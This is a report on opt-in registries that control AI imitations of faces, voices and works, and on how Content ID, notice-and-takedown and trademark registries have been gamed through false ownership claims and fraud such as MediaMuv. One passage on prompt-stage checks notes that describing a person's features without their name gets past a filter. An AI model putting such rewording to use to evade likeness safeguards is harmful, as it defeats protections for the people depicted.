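# How Opt-In Registries for AI Outputs Are Gamed and Misapplied

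## What an opt-in registry for AI outputs is and what it copies

An opt-in registry for AI outputs is a database of things that generative AI can imitate, such as faces, voices, fictional characters and artists' bodies of work. People and companies add themselves or their property and set rules for how each entry may be used. A video platform or an AI developer then compares outputs, or requests for outputs, with the database and blocks, removes, labels or licenses whatever comes too close to an entry. YouTube has run a registry of faces since 2025 and added voices in September 2026. A nonprofit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett opened another, the Human Consent Registry, in June 2026.

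Opt-in registries for AI outputs spare people from having to search millions of uploads for fakes of themselves. They reuse much of two older copyright procedures. Since 1998, US law has let rights holders get material taken off websites by sending a notice, and since 2007, YouTube's Content ID system has automatically compared uploads with copyright owners' recordings and acted on the results. Both procedures handle piracy on a scale that no court could, but they have also removed lawful videos and attracted people who file claims on material they do not own. Faces are harder to check than sound recordings because software can compare a copied recording with the original second by second, while a video that seems to show someone's face may show a lookalike, an impressionist or a satire.

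### The parts of a registry

Suppose a finance minister registers her face and voice with a video platform. A comedian then uses an AI video generator to make a sketch in which she tries to return a used sofa without a receipt, and posts it on that platform.

The minister's face and voice, together with the rules she has set for them, form one registered item, called an entry. An entry can also hold a character, a song or a style, meaning the manner common to an artist's works rather than any single work. The minister is the claimant, the person or company that registers an entry or makes a claim under it. The comedian is the uploader, the person whose video or other output the claim targets. The entry protects the minister's likeness, meaning her recognisable face, voice and other identifying features. The comedian has made a digital replica, a realistic computer-made representation of an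 identifiable person's voice or appearance.

The platform's software compares the sketch with the entry and finds a match, meaning that the face resembles the minister's closely enough to act on. Matching software usually produces a similarity score, and the operator sets the threshold for a match. The score doesn't show whether the minister agreed to the video or whether the video is a joke.

A remedy is the action a platform takes after a match. The platform might block the sketch before anyone sees it, remove it later, label it as AI-made, or leave it up and track its audience for the minister. It might also give her a share of the advertising revenue from the sketch that mocks her. The comedian's first objection through the platform's own procedure is a dispute. A counter-notice is a more formal legal statement that the material was wrongly removed, and it may lead to the material's return.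 US copyright law provides for counter-notices, but as of June 2026 federal law had no equivalent for claims about a face.

The minister's claim against the sketch may well be misapplied, meaning that it rests on a valid entry but targets an output the entry does not cover, such as a parody or a lookalike. A false claim is one the claimant has no right to make, whatever the motive. If an impostor had registered the minister's face, every claim under that entry would be false, and so would the claims of a former agent who honestly believed he still represented her. A bad-faith claim is a false claim made knowingly, to get money, apply pressure or silence someone. These categories can overlap. If the minister knows that the platform's rules protect the sketch and files anyway to keep it offline until polling day, her misapplied claim becomes a bad-faith one, even though her identity documents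 are valid.

Some of the damage does not appear in any claims database. After losing a week's audience, the comedian may set the next sketch in an invented country or drop it. This is the registry's chilling effect, in which people do not make or publish lawful work because they fear a claim.

### Two meanings of "opt-in"

People use "opt-in" for two rules that have nearly opposite effects. Opt-in protection leaves a person's likeness open to use unless they register, so the people whom AI might imitate have to act. Under opt-in use, nobody may use a likeness until its owner gives permission, so whoever wants to make a video has to get that permission first. OpenAI's Sora video app set out to apply this second rule to living people, who had to record their own faces before anyone could generate them.

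The same database can serve either rule, depending on how an operator treats a search that finds no entry. Suppose the comedian's next sketch features a junior minister who has never registered. Under opt-in protection the operator allows the sketch, while under opt-in use the operator blocks it until the minister agrees, which he has no reason to do. Opt-in use therefore covers people who have never heard of the registry, but it also gives every official a veto over satire without having to register.

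YouTube's system is opt-in protection. Its software can identify only people who have enrolled, and everyone else has to find fakes of themselves and complain manually. The Human Consent Registry is harder to classify. Its founders describe it in terms of permission, but the database covers only people who have signed up. The AI company or the law has to determine what a missing entry means.

### Training data and outputs

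Registries and similar signals can also govern two separate acts. One is training, in which a developer copies pictures, recordings and text in bulk to build a model. The other is output, in which the finished model produces something for a user.

Most existing permission signals concern training and the collection of data for it. The oldest in wide use is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers (programs that copy web pages) which parts of the site they may fetch. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), an open protocol from late 2025, adds terms to this yes or no. The sample file in RSL Standard's *The content rights standard for the Internet* permits AI training on a site in return for a subscription. The law firm Venable lists several rivals in *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), including Spawning's ai.txt, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task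 Force, and Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl.

Control over training does not give control over outputs. Even if the minister kept every photograph of herself out of a model's training data, the comedian could still upload a press photograph and have the generator animate it. Conversely, a generator that blocks images of her face may have been trained on thousands of pictures of her. Mistakes also have different effects. A wrongful exclusion from training deprives a developer of one item among billions, while a wrongful block on an output stops a particular person from making or showing a particular work. Errors in Content ID and copyright notices are of the second kind, so their history is mainly relevant to registries that check outputs.

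Enforcement also differs. RSL's featured supporters include Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver other people's web pages and can block a crawler before it reaches the site. No such intermediary sits between a generator and its user, so either the AI company has to apply the check itself or a platform has to apply it later, when the user tries to publish.

### Four places to check

An operator can check a registry at any of four points between the comedian's idea and the audience, and the point chosen determines who ever learns of the decision.

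At the prompt stage, a filter checks the text or reference picture the user submits. It can refuse a request that names the minister or includes a photograph of her face. The comedian sees a refusal, often without a reason. The minister is not notified, and only the AI company has a record. This check takes little compute because no video exists yet, but careful wording can get past it. For example, a request for a tall woman with a grey bob at a budget podium does not contain the minister's name.

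A company can also build the control into generation. It can train the model to avoid producing certain faces, use software to rewrite the prompt before the model receives it, or load a person's face only for users whom that person has authorised. If the video then shows a stranger at the podium, even the comedian may not know whether a rule or a bad render caused it.

A check on the finished output compares the frames and soundtrack with the registry before the user can download them. It can catch the minister's face no matter how the comedian described her. The comedian waits for the render and then gets an error message, and the company has paid to make a video it throws away. The minister still learns nothing unless the company chooses to tell her.

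The last point is the upload, when the comedian posts the video and the hosting platform compares it with its registry. This check works whichever generator made the video, even an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) running on a home computer, where no company can refuse the prompt. But it covers only videos posted to that platform. The upload is also the first point at which both sides can find out what has happened. The minister sees the sketch in a list of matches, and the comedian hears about it if the minister acts.

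An upload claim involves an existing video, a claimant and a dispute procedure. If an AI tool refuses a prompt, no video is made, so nobody can later judge whether it would have been lawful parody, and outsiders cannot count refusals unless the company publishes them. Nearly everything known about wrong claims comes from checks at or after upload. The same errors would be much harder to find at the prompt, even if they were more common.

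### Notice-and-takedown

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) created the notice-and-takedown procedure. The Act protects websites that host users' uploads from having to pay damages for their users' infringements, provided they meet several conditions. This protection is called a safe harbour, and its central condition is that the host promptly removes material after a proper notice.

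The sender of a notice has to identify the copyrighted work and the copy, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the owner. The perjury clause covers only that authorisation, so a sender who misjudges a parody in good faith has not committed perjury. The host then takes the material down and informs the uploader.

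An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. In it, they must give their name and address, declare under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith the removal was an error, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The host then puts the material back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the claimant has gone to court by then. No judge reviews the material before the host removes it, or afterwards unless one side sues.

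Notice-and-takedown involves no registry. Each notice covers only the copies it identifies, and the Act does not oblige the host to search for others, so the rights holder has to find them.

### Content ID

YouTube built Content ID to take over that search. It is a private system, separate from the statute, and is open to copyright owners who meet YouTube's criteria, in practice those with substantial catalogues. Owners submit reference files, which are copies of the songs, films or broadcasts they want to protect. Software reduces each file to a fingerprint, a compact numerical summary that stays recognisable after small changes such as recompression, and compares uploads with the whole collection.

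For each reference file, the owner also chooses in advance whether to block matching videos, take their advertising revenue, or leave them alone and collect viewing figures. This policy can differ by country. When the software finds a match, it applies the policy at once, usually without anyone watching the video first. An uploader can dispute the claim, but the dispute goes first to the claimant, who decides whether to drop the claim.

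YouTube counted 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025. Over 99% were automated, and in the rest a person picked out a particular video. At this volume, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 2.5 million wrong claims a year.

If the comedian had played a few bars of a hit song under the sofa sketch, Content ID could have claimed the video within minutes. But its fingerprints can't identify the minister's face, because the sketch isn't a copy of anyone's recording. YouTube's newer system fills that gap.

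### YouTube likeness detection

YouTube describes likeness detection on its help page as a counterpart of Content ID that searches for a creator's likeness instead of copyrighted content. The comparison is fair for how the search works but misleading about what happens after a match.

The tool opened in 2025 to members of the YouTube Partner Program, the scheme through which channels earn money from YouTube. In 2026 the company added a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists, announced in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*. In May 2026 it opened the tool to all eligible creators aged 18 or over, though the tool remained unavailable in some countries.

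To enrol, a person submits a government-issued identity document and a short selfie video, then waits up to five days for verification. The video helps prove that the applicant is the person on the document, and the software compares other people's uploads against it, much as Content ID compares uploads against a reference file. The software also uses images of the face from the creator's own videos. YouTube keeps the resulting template, with the person's legal name, for up to three years after their last sign-in, unless they withdraw first.

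The software searches each new upload once, so it would apparently miss a fake that was already on the site when the minister enrolled. To find enrolled faces, the software has to detect every face in a video, including children's. YouTube promises to discard the data for faces that match no one in the registry.

For most of its first year, YouTube's likeness detection tool compared only faces, and someone whose voice turned up in an AI song had to file a complaint by hand. YouTube added voice on 24 September 2026, according to Macdonald (2026), *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. Macdonald describes voice as an additional layer that should make matches more accurate. The tool may therefore use voice mainly to confirm face matches, and Macdonald doesn't say how it treats a cloned voice over a cartoon, where there is no face to match.

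A matched video goes on a review list, and nothing else happens until a person acts. According to the help page, the enrolled creator can ask for removal under YouTube's privacy rules, send a copyright removal request, or archive the match and leave the video online. The channel's managers and editors can also review matches and file privacy reports on the creator's behalf, without having their own identity checked. The list has included genuine footage, such as clips of the creator's own videos reposted by other channels, which the privacy rules don't cover but copyright may.

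YouTube staff then review the privacy request, and may see a still from the selfie video to help them recognise the person. They weigh several factors, including whether the video is parody or satire. When YouTube announced the pilot for officials, it said that "detection does not guarantee removal" and that it keeps satire even of world leaders. So the minister's office may find the sofa sketch within hours of it being posted and still fail to get it removed.

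The sketch is more likely to be removed if it includes a few seconds of video from the minister's own channel, because her office could then choose the copyright request from the same menu. That request would go through the DMCA process instead of the privacy process, and the host's legal protection under the DMCA depends on prompt removal. The help page reminds claimants to consider fair use (the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, including for parody) before they send a copyright request.

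Likeness detection copies the reference file and the scan from Content ID, and the individual complaint from notice-and-takedown. It leaves out Content ID's automatic remedy, the main reason Content ID is fast. The privacy complaint process rests on YouTube's own policies, which bind only YouTube and its uploaders, so a video removed from YouTube can stay up on other sites.

### The Human Consent Registry

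The nonprofit behind the Human Consent Registry launched on 12 May 2026, when RSL Media (2026) published the Human Consent Standard, a specification for writing machine-readable permissions. The registry, a database of such permissions, opened on 23 June with an event at the European Parliament in Brussels. The organisation has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation, partly to dispel the impression that it sells licences.

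RSL Media's launch announcement, *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026), describes four steps: register, declare, encode, verify. A person verifies their identity and then declares whether AI systems may use it, with the options allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. Software turns the choice into a machine-readable signal that AI systems "will be able to check". Registration is free, and people can register through an agent, guild or manager if they have one. The registry started with identity, which covers name, image, voice, movement and other personal attributes, and was to add works, characters and marks (logos and trademarks) later.

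The Human Consent Standard's design draws more on robots.txt than on Content ID. RSL Media built it on Really Simple Licensing (RSL), and RightsTech's *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes* classes it as technically a module within that protocol. Robots.txt and RSL attach permissions to a website or a file, whereas the standard attaches them to the underlying work, person or character, wherever it appears. This is an ambitious extension, because a crawler always has the address of the page it is fetching, while a generator has no equally simple way to identify whose face appears in its output.

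The sign-up form appears to leave that difficulty to others. Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness* reports that the form collects a name, a profession and links such as a website or social media account from residents of the United States and the European Union. An AI company could easily look up the minister if the comedian typed her name. But with only a generated face, the company would first need its own software to work out whose it was. None of the four steps in the launch announcement involves comparing an output with an entry. In the invented case, the registry would supply the entries, and the AI company would have to supply the match, the remedy and any procedure for disputes.

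Accounts also differ on when the check should happen. Gizmodo describes a check before a person's likeness enters training data. Venable describes one before AI platforms ingest or generate protected material, which covers both training and outputs. RSL Media describes, more loosely, a check before systems use protected rights. If the check applies only to training, a developer could honour "prohibited" by dropping the minister's photographs from its next training run and still animate any picture of her that a user uploads.

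The three settings also don't distinguish satire from fraud, so a service that treats "prohibited" as final will refuse both. A registrant could write an exception for satire into "allowed with terms", but a politician has little reason to do so. Venable warns that the same setting could hurt performers, because studios and distributors could make broad AI permissions a standard contract term that they must accept to get work.

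According to Venable's analysis, the registry's standard is voluntary, lacks the force of law and gives registrants no new ground on which to sue, and AI companies can decline to query it. The firm thinks the registry is useful for now as evidence, since an entry documents what a person had and had not agreed to. Newman (2026), in *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU*, similarly says that timestamped records could help regulators and rights holders challenge unauthorised uses. A statute such as the NO FAKES bill, which had not passed as of June 2026, could make those records matter more.

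As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have publicly committed to querying the registry. The supporters listed in the Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* are actors, film-makers, the talent agency CAA and a musicians' coalition; none is an AI developer. The closest to an exception is Scott Mann, co-chief executive of Flawless, which makes AI tools for film editing and dubbing. In the launch announcement he praised the registry but did not promise to consult it. Venable expected reputational pressure to bring in responsible AI companies, but half a year later there is little sign of that. For now, the registry can hardly cause the errors common in Content ID, because nothing happens when an output matches. That risk would begin when a large developer first connected the registry to a generator.

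The four systems compare as follows.

| System | What people register | Who checks | What a match does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-takedown | Nothing; each notice names a work and a copy | The rights holder, by searching | Removal, with possible return after a counter-notice | Hosts that want the US safe harbour |
| Content ID | Reference files of songs, films and broadcasts | YouTube's software | Blocks, takes revenue or tracks, by a policy set in advance | YouTube and its uploaders |
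| YouTube likeness detection | An adult's face and, since September 2026, voice | YouTube's software, once per new upload | Adds the video to a review list; removal needs a request and YouTube's agreement | YouTube and its uploaders |
| Human Consent Registry | A person's identity; works, characters and marks planned | Any AI company that chooses to query it | Whatever that company decides | Nobody |

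Other services have appeared since the registry opened. On 25 June 2026, PersonaShield (2026), a Las Vegas company, announced a platform to give creators, influencers and public figures control over their likeness. On 23 July, Authentic Interactions (2026), of San Francisco, announced the Digital Likeness Directive, which it presents as an open standard for controlling AI recreations of people. Both descriptions are the vendors' own. A consent platform or standard works as a registry for AI outputs only when a generator or host checks outputs against it, and neither announcement is evidence that any does.

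Venable had already warned that competing standards could reproduce the fragmentation that the Human Consent Standard was meant to fix. A minister who wants to be covered everywhere would have to enrol with each service and prove her identity each time. If she had ticked "prohibited" in one database and her agent had ticked "allowed with terms" in another, a developer willing to respect her wishes would have to choose which to trust.

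## Checking who registers and what they claim to own

A registry operator has to check that each registrant is who they say they are and that they have the right to control what they are registering. The second check is usually harder. A man who wants to register the voice of the finance minister's late father can prove his own identity with a passport, but the passport won't show whether he has any say over the voice.

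The operator also has to decide how hard it should be to register. If anyone can register, impostors get in as easily as honest applicants, and one false entry can affect every later output that resembles it. Restricting access should make false entries rarer, but it leaves people without a large catalogue or specialist staff unprotected. YouTube has run copyright tools of both kinds for years. It publishes figures on abuse of the open tool, and outside researchers have tested the restricted one.

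### Open and restricted tools at YouTube

Any copyright owner can use an online form to ask YouTube to remove a video, which is the platform's version of notice-and-takedown. YouTube grants access to its more powerful tools according to how often applicants need to manage copyright, what resources they have for it, and how well they understand the law. Content ID applicants must also own exclusive rights to a substantial body of material. Once admitted, though, they declare for themselves who owns each item.

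The table compares the tools. The last column gives the share of removal requests in the second half of 2023 that YouTube reviewers rejected as likely false ownership claims.

| Tool | Who can use it | Likely false ownership claims |
|---|---|---|
| Removal form | Anyone | 6.17% |
| Copyright Match Tool, which lists possible copies for review | YouTube Partner Program members and people who have already sent a valid request | 0.96% |
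| Enterprise form for bulk requests | Content ID partners and a few other vetted rights holders and anti-piracy firms | 0.00% |
| Content ID | Approved record labels, film studios and similar companies | No figure, because its claims are not removal requests |

The rate of false ownership claims caught on the open form has stayed high for years. It was 8.6% in the first half of 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*, and over 5% in the second half of 2022. For 2025, TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports a rate above 6%, more than ten times that of the other removal tools. It also reports about 267,000 counter-notices, equal to 9.9% of removals through the form, which implies about 2.7 million removals. At 6%, YouTube's reviewers would have caught at least 160,000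 false ownership claims that year.

YouTube describes abusers who send requests under a fake name, abusers who target a competitor's videos, and "backdaters" who pretend to have made a video before its real author did. Honest mistakes are about as common as abuse. YouTube rejected another 6.48% of requests through the form as invalid, and one of its examples is a fan who asks for a removal on a creator's behalf without authority.

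These figures support restricting access, but they include only the false claims that reviewers noticed, so they miss skilful forgeries. They also leave out Content ID, where nobody reviews most claims before they take effect and a false entry does more harm. YouTube gives the example of a news channel that submitted public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as its own. Content ID then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's.

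Restricting access to Content ID keeps its number of users small. In 2025, 295,531 rights holders used the open form and 4,454 used Content ID. Smaller owners can use Content ID through a distributor or another service provider that has access, usually for a fee or a share of the revenue.

### An audit of Content ID

In *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) tested how well the restricted system works. They put music whose legal status they knew into blank-screen videos, uploaded the videos to YouTube as private, and recorded every claim, including the claimant, the right claimed and the countries covered. The paper is a preliminary draft, so details may change, but Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert had already given the two main error rates in a public conference abstract, *Out of Tune?*.

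A music recording usually involves two rights, one in the composition and one in the recording itself. Content ID first looks for a matching recording and, if it finds none, compares the melody with those in its database. A video of a pianist playing a protected song at home can therefore draw a claim from the songwriter's publisher, even though the pianist did not copy a recording.

The largest test used 4,000 copyrighted commercial recordings. The researchers drew 30-second clips from a list of about 907,000 Spotify tracks, ranging from obscure to popular. If every owner had registered and enforced their rights, Content ID would have claimed nearly all of the clips. It claimed 2,186, or 54.7%. When it made a claim, it identified the right work 97.9% of the time.

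Content ID's coverage depended heavily on who had released the track. It claimed about 90% of tracks from Universal, Sony, Warner and their subsidiaries, and just over half of the others. Between the least and the most popular tracks, the chance of a claim rose by about 67 percentage points for independent labels and about 25 for the majors. Obscure recordings on major labels were therefore fairly well protected, while independent musicians got dependable protection mainly after becoming popular.

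Part of this gap may be voluntary. Some independent labels cannot get access, some find the intermediaries' fees too high, and some may decide that the likely revenue isn't worth the effort. Arnórsson and colleagues could not tell these groups apart and do not treat the whole gap as exclusion.

To measure wrongful claims, the team uploaded 790 classical recordings, including concerts from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston and Bach played by the pianist Kimiko Ishizaka. The compositions were out of copyright, and the recordings carried Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them and made them ineligible for Content ID under YouTube's rules. Even so, 359 of the recordings, or 45.4%, received Content ID claims.

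A German music professor had run into the same problem on a much smaller scale. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*, he received a claim within three minutes of uploading a video with copyright-free music in the background. He then opened a test account, posted more excerpts of copyright-free music, and received claims on works by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner.

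The audit's last test concerned differences in copyright between countries. Copyright in a composition lasts for 70 years after the composer's death in the European Union, while in the United States the term for older works depends mostly on when they were published. Shostakovich's First Symphony, published in 1927, is free to use in the United States but protected in the EU until 2045. His Fifth, published in 1939, is protected in both. A Content ID claim can be limited to certain territories, so a claim on the First Symphony should exclude the United States.

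The researchers collected recordings of 630 such compositions by 22 composers, which produced 1,696 pairings of a composition with a Content ID entry. Of the claims on compositions in the US public domain, 49% still covered the United States, compared with 62% for compositions still protected there. This modest gap shrank to between 6 and 10 points when the researchers compared works by the same composer. They had to estimate the works' legal status from publication dates, notes in a public archive of scores, and an AI model with web search, but the three methods gave similar results.

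The 45.4% rate for classical recordings is the chance that Content ID will claim a recording of a kind that should never be claimed, not the share of all its claims that are wrong. These recordings are a hard case because many performers have recorded the same old pieces. Most of the 2.5 billion claims a year concern recent commercial music, which the audit found Content ID matches far better. The result is a warning mainly about material that nobody owns, such as a sonata, a folk song or a common artistic manner.

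### Correct matches and wrong owners

A claim can go wrong because the software misidentifies the music, or because it identifies the music correctly but acts on a false statement about who owns it. Arnórsson and colleagues blame most of the trouble on ownership data and access rules.

The audit's case is strongest for the missed claims. Google engineers tested a similar music-recognition method in 2007 and found that it identified at least 90% of tracks, even from short, degraded clips. After allowing for that margin, the audit still found that between 40% and 46% of protected tracks went without a correct claim. Recognition errors cannot explain that many misses, so either the tracks had no entries or their owners had chosen not to enforce them.

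The border errors also come from the data publishers submit. When a publisher registers a composition, it lists the countries where it holds the rights, but YouTube doesn't ask when those rights expire. The publishers appear to have listed the same countries for a composer's whole catalogue. Content ID can then correctly recognise a composition that is in the public domain in the United States and still claim it there, because the publisher's entry lists that country. Disputing the claim would release one video at best.

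Bad ownership data also explains some of the wrongful claims on the classical recordings. The 359 videos drew 417 claims, because one video can attract several. One claimant, listed in Content ID as LatinAutorPerf, was named in 81 of the claims (19.4%), more than twice as many as the next. Arnórsson and colleagues found that its claims rested on wrong information about composers. For instance, the entry for a piece by Haydn, who died in 1809, credited Béla Bartók, who died in 1945.

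The audit describes the pattern as consistent with copyfraud, the false assertion of copyright over free works. But it cannot establish intent, and a careless bulk import of composers' names could produce the same labels. The earlier abstract attributed the 45% rate to "copyright trolls", which overstates what the later counts show. Four in five of the wrongful claims did not name this claimant, and Universal, Sony and Warner all appear on the list.

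Matching contributed to most of the other errors. Of the 417 claims, 386 named the right composition, but all 417 pointed to the wrong recording. Content ID might, for example, match a 1960s performance of a Bach suite to another artist's 2010 recording. In 295 cases the claim was on the recording itself. A label that owned the 2010 recording could have registered it honestly, with perfect documents, and still claimed someone else's performance. Stricter admission would have prevented the claims on the free compositions, but not the claims on recordings.

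Verified ownership is necessary but not enough. Leaving ownership unverified is also a financial choice, because checking entries costs the platform money while most of the harm from a bad entry falls on uploaders and on small owners outside the system. In a simple economic model by Arnórsson and colleagues, a platform that maximises its own payoff restricts access and spends too little on the quality of ownership data.

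### MediaMuv

Applicants can deliberately submit false ownership data, as two men in Arizona did. In 2016, Webster Batista noticed that many songs on the internet were earning no advertising money. He uploaded some to YouTube as his own and began to receive royalties. Early the next year, he and Jose Teran set up a company, MediaMuv, to do this in bulk.

Batista described the method in his plea agreement, which TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam* quotes. The partners hired more than five people, who used a search tool to find Latin music on YouTube that nobody had monetised. They downloaded the songs, uploaded them to YouTube's rights-management system and claimed to own them. When other users posted the same songs, the advertising revenue went to MediaMuv. The company claimed more than 50,000 titles and took in about $23.4 million between 2017 and 2021.

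Much of the partners' deception consisted of signing a contract, though they also used forged documents. According to Phoenix New Times' *Federal Indictment Alleges “YouTube Thieves” Scammed Music Artists*, they declared that MediaMuv was the "writer, author, publisher, copyright holder, and creator" of thousands of songs. The indictment lists what they collected on individual songs, including more than $100,000 for the 1979 song "Me Llamas".

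Accounts differ on how MediaMuv got access to Content ID, which is a restricted system. The plea agreement describes a contract between MediaMuv and YouTube, and a second one with a company that helped administer the songs. TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* says instead that MediaMuv was never a direct member and worked through a trusted third party. Intermediaries give small musicians a way into Content ID, but they also give one to anyone who can persuade them.

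Complaints did not stop the scheme quickly either. Users were complaining about MediaMuv on Google's support forums as early as 2017, and one complaint drew more than 150 replies, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men* (2021). Some had found that MediaMuv was claiming songs they had made themselves. The two men were indicted in November 2021, and both pleaded guilty. Teran received 70 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona's *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023), and Batista received 46. Hundreds of artists later came forward, and the court ordered restitution of $3.3 million, about a seventh of the takings, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*.

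MediaMuv picked songs that nobody had registered. Content ID flags conflicts between partners, so it would have flagged an entry for a famous song that a label had already registered. An unregistered song has no existing entry to conflict with a false one. People who have not joined an opt-in system are therefore exposed to false registration as well as to copying.

### Registering a copy before the original

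Generative AI makes it easy to produce something close to an artist's work and register it under another name. Clear cases of someone using an AI copy to claim the original artist's own work are still hard to find, and neither of the two best-documented incidents quite qualifies.

Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, discovered in January 2026 that someone had put AI-generated covers of her songs on her Spotify profile. On 25 March a user called "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos through Vydia, a music distributor with Content ID access, and never made them public. The user then claimed several of Campbell's own YouTube videos. YouTube told her that she was sharing the revenue from her performance of "Darling Corey" with its copyright owners. The songs are in the public domain, so the only rights anyone could own were in her recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician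 had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) describes the case, largely from reporting by The Verge.

Vydia released the claims and banned the user. Its founder, Roy LaManna, says that the covers and the claims were separate incidents and that the claims did not involve AI, because Content ID needs an exact match. He suspects that somebody noticed Campbell had not registered her recordings and registered them first, which was also MediaMuv's method. His explanation is plausible, but the exact-match argument is weaker than he suggests. In the audit, Content ID repeatedly matched different performances of the same classical piece, and its melody check exists to recognise new versions. An AI cover could conceivably trigger a claim against the song it imitates, although nobody has shown that this happened to Campbell.

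LaManna also said that only 0.02% of Vydia's more than 6 million Content ID claims, or about 1,200, had proved invalid. That figure includes only the claims somebody found to be wrong, so MediaMuv's early record would have looked just as good.

Someone laid an AI-generated voice over "Promise", Akira Yamaoka's piece for the video game *Silent Hill 2*, and used the result to file a copyright strike against Nubzombie, a YouTuber who had posted a playthrough of the game. A second account soon did much the same, according to Techdirt's *YouTuber Copyright Struck After Others Layer AI Voiceovers On Video Game Music*. Anyone who registers an altered copy of a piece in this way can make claims against any video that lawfully contains the original.

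People also falsely attribute AI outputs to real artists. In 2025 an AI-made song appeared on the Spotify profile of the band Here We Go Magic. Spotify said it would remove the song. Temple, a member of the band, told NPR that the culprits were probably targeting small or dormant acts that might not be checking (Michigan Public, 2025). Spotify is now testing a feature that lets artists approve releases before they appear on their profiles. This check on new entries works for artists who are alive and monitoring their profiles.

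### Common words and invented brands

Trademark owners have also had registries of this kind, and their applicants often held genuine rights. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, opened the Trademark Clearinghouse in 2013, when hundreds of new endings such as .shop and .london were about to join .com. A company could record a trademark there once and then buy the matching name under each new ending during a "sunrise" period, before the public could. Later buyers who asked for a matching name saw a warning notice.

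The Clearinghouse checked that the trademark existed and, for early purchases, that the owner used it. It compared only the text of the mark with the text of the domain name. But a trademark covers a word only for particular goods, so a company may own "Apple" for computers without owning it for fruit. An applicant with a valid trademark on an ordinary word for some narrow product could therefore get priority for that word under every new domain ending. When the consultancy Analysis Group reviewed the system for ICANN, the terms most often linked to the warning notices included "smart", "hotel", "love" and "cloud".

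People had already deliberately exploited this in an earlier sunrise period. Before the .eu ending opened to the public in 2006, an Austrian company registered 33 ordinary German words as trademarks in Sweden, with an ampersand before and after each letter. One was "&R&E&I&F&E&N&", registered for safety belts. The rules for converting trademarks into domain names allowed the company to drop the ampersands, and it obtained reifen.eu, from the German word for tyres. Every document in the application was genuine, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that conduct of this kind could amount to bad faith.

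Amazon's Brand Registry affected the public record itself. It gives sellers more control over product listings and tools for reporting counterfeits. Since 2017 it has generally required a trademark registration or, more recently, a pending application. In US law, a business gains trademark rights by using a name in trade, and registration only strengthens them. In *Amazon's Quiet Overhaul of the Trademark System*, the law professors Jeanne Fromer and Mark McKenna argue that Amazon's requirement has in practice made registration what counts for Amazon sellers.

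Amazon's requirement that sellers have a trademark to enter its brand registry has been linked to a surge of filings at the US Patent and Trademark Office, many for meaningless strings of letters. A seller of phone cables who only wants to enter the registry has little use for a memorable name. A random string is quick to register because no one else is using it and it doesn't describe the product. The office's examiners have to process these marks, and later applicants have to search through them. Amazon relied on a public office to do the checking, and sellers responded by filing whatever that office would approve.

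AI registries could have the same effect if they accept outside paperwork as proof. If a registry admitted any character for which the applicant held a copyright or trademark certificate, people would file for certificates to enter the registry, and the certificates would become weaker and weaker evidence that the character was theirs.

### False entries for faces, voices and styles

A registry of living people's faces can verify claims much more easily than Content ID can, because applicants bring their own faces to the check, while a record company's employee can't prove the company owns a song by appearing in person. The operator can record a short live video, compare it with an identity document, and build the entry from that same video. An impostor who uses his own face then enrols only himself. To enrol someone else, such as a finance minister, he would need a forged or stolen document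 and a fake video that passes the liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. YouTube's likeness detection asks for a document and a selfie video.

Impostors should rarely be able to enrol as living adults in registries that make both checks. That is fairly certain as long as liveness checks can detect generated video, though they may not always be able to. Registries that accept a name and a link to a social media account should expect many more impostors, particularly if an entry can earn money. YouTube's likeness tool pays nothing, so a false entry there is useful mainly for harassing someone or getting videos removed. A registry that collected licence fees would attract people like Batista and Teran, who would probably target retired actors, regional singers and dead performers whose families had never heard of the registry, rather than film stars.

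The advantage disappears when someone registers on another person's behalf, because an agent's face doesn't match the client's and a dead singer cannot take a liveness test. False claims by agents, former agents and relatives are therefore the most likely admission failure for likeness, and many of these claimants will sincerely believe they have the right. The operator needs a signed mandate that states what the agent may do and until when, and needs to confirm it with the client through contact details that the agent did not supply. For an estate, the operator needs probate papers or a court order, though two heirs may both have valid papers and disagree. California protects a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death and New York for 40, so an entry for a dead actor would need to list each territory with its own end date.

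Checking identity documents does not prevent confusion between people who share a name. Two actors called James Reid can both present genuine passports. If a registry stores permissions by name, and one of them has chosen "prohibited" and the other "allowed with terms", an AI company that looks up "James Reid" gets contradictory answers. It might also refuse a request about a third James Reid, a historical figure. Such errors are close to certain in any large registry that works by name. The Clearinghouse had the same weakness because it matched words regardless of what they referred to. Tying each permission to a face or voice template instead of a name would solve most of this for finished images and recordings, but would not help a filter that reads only the text of a prompt.

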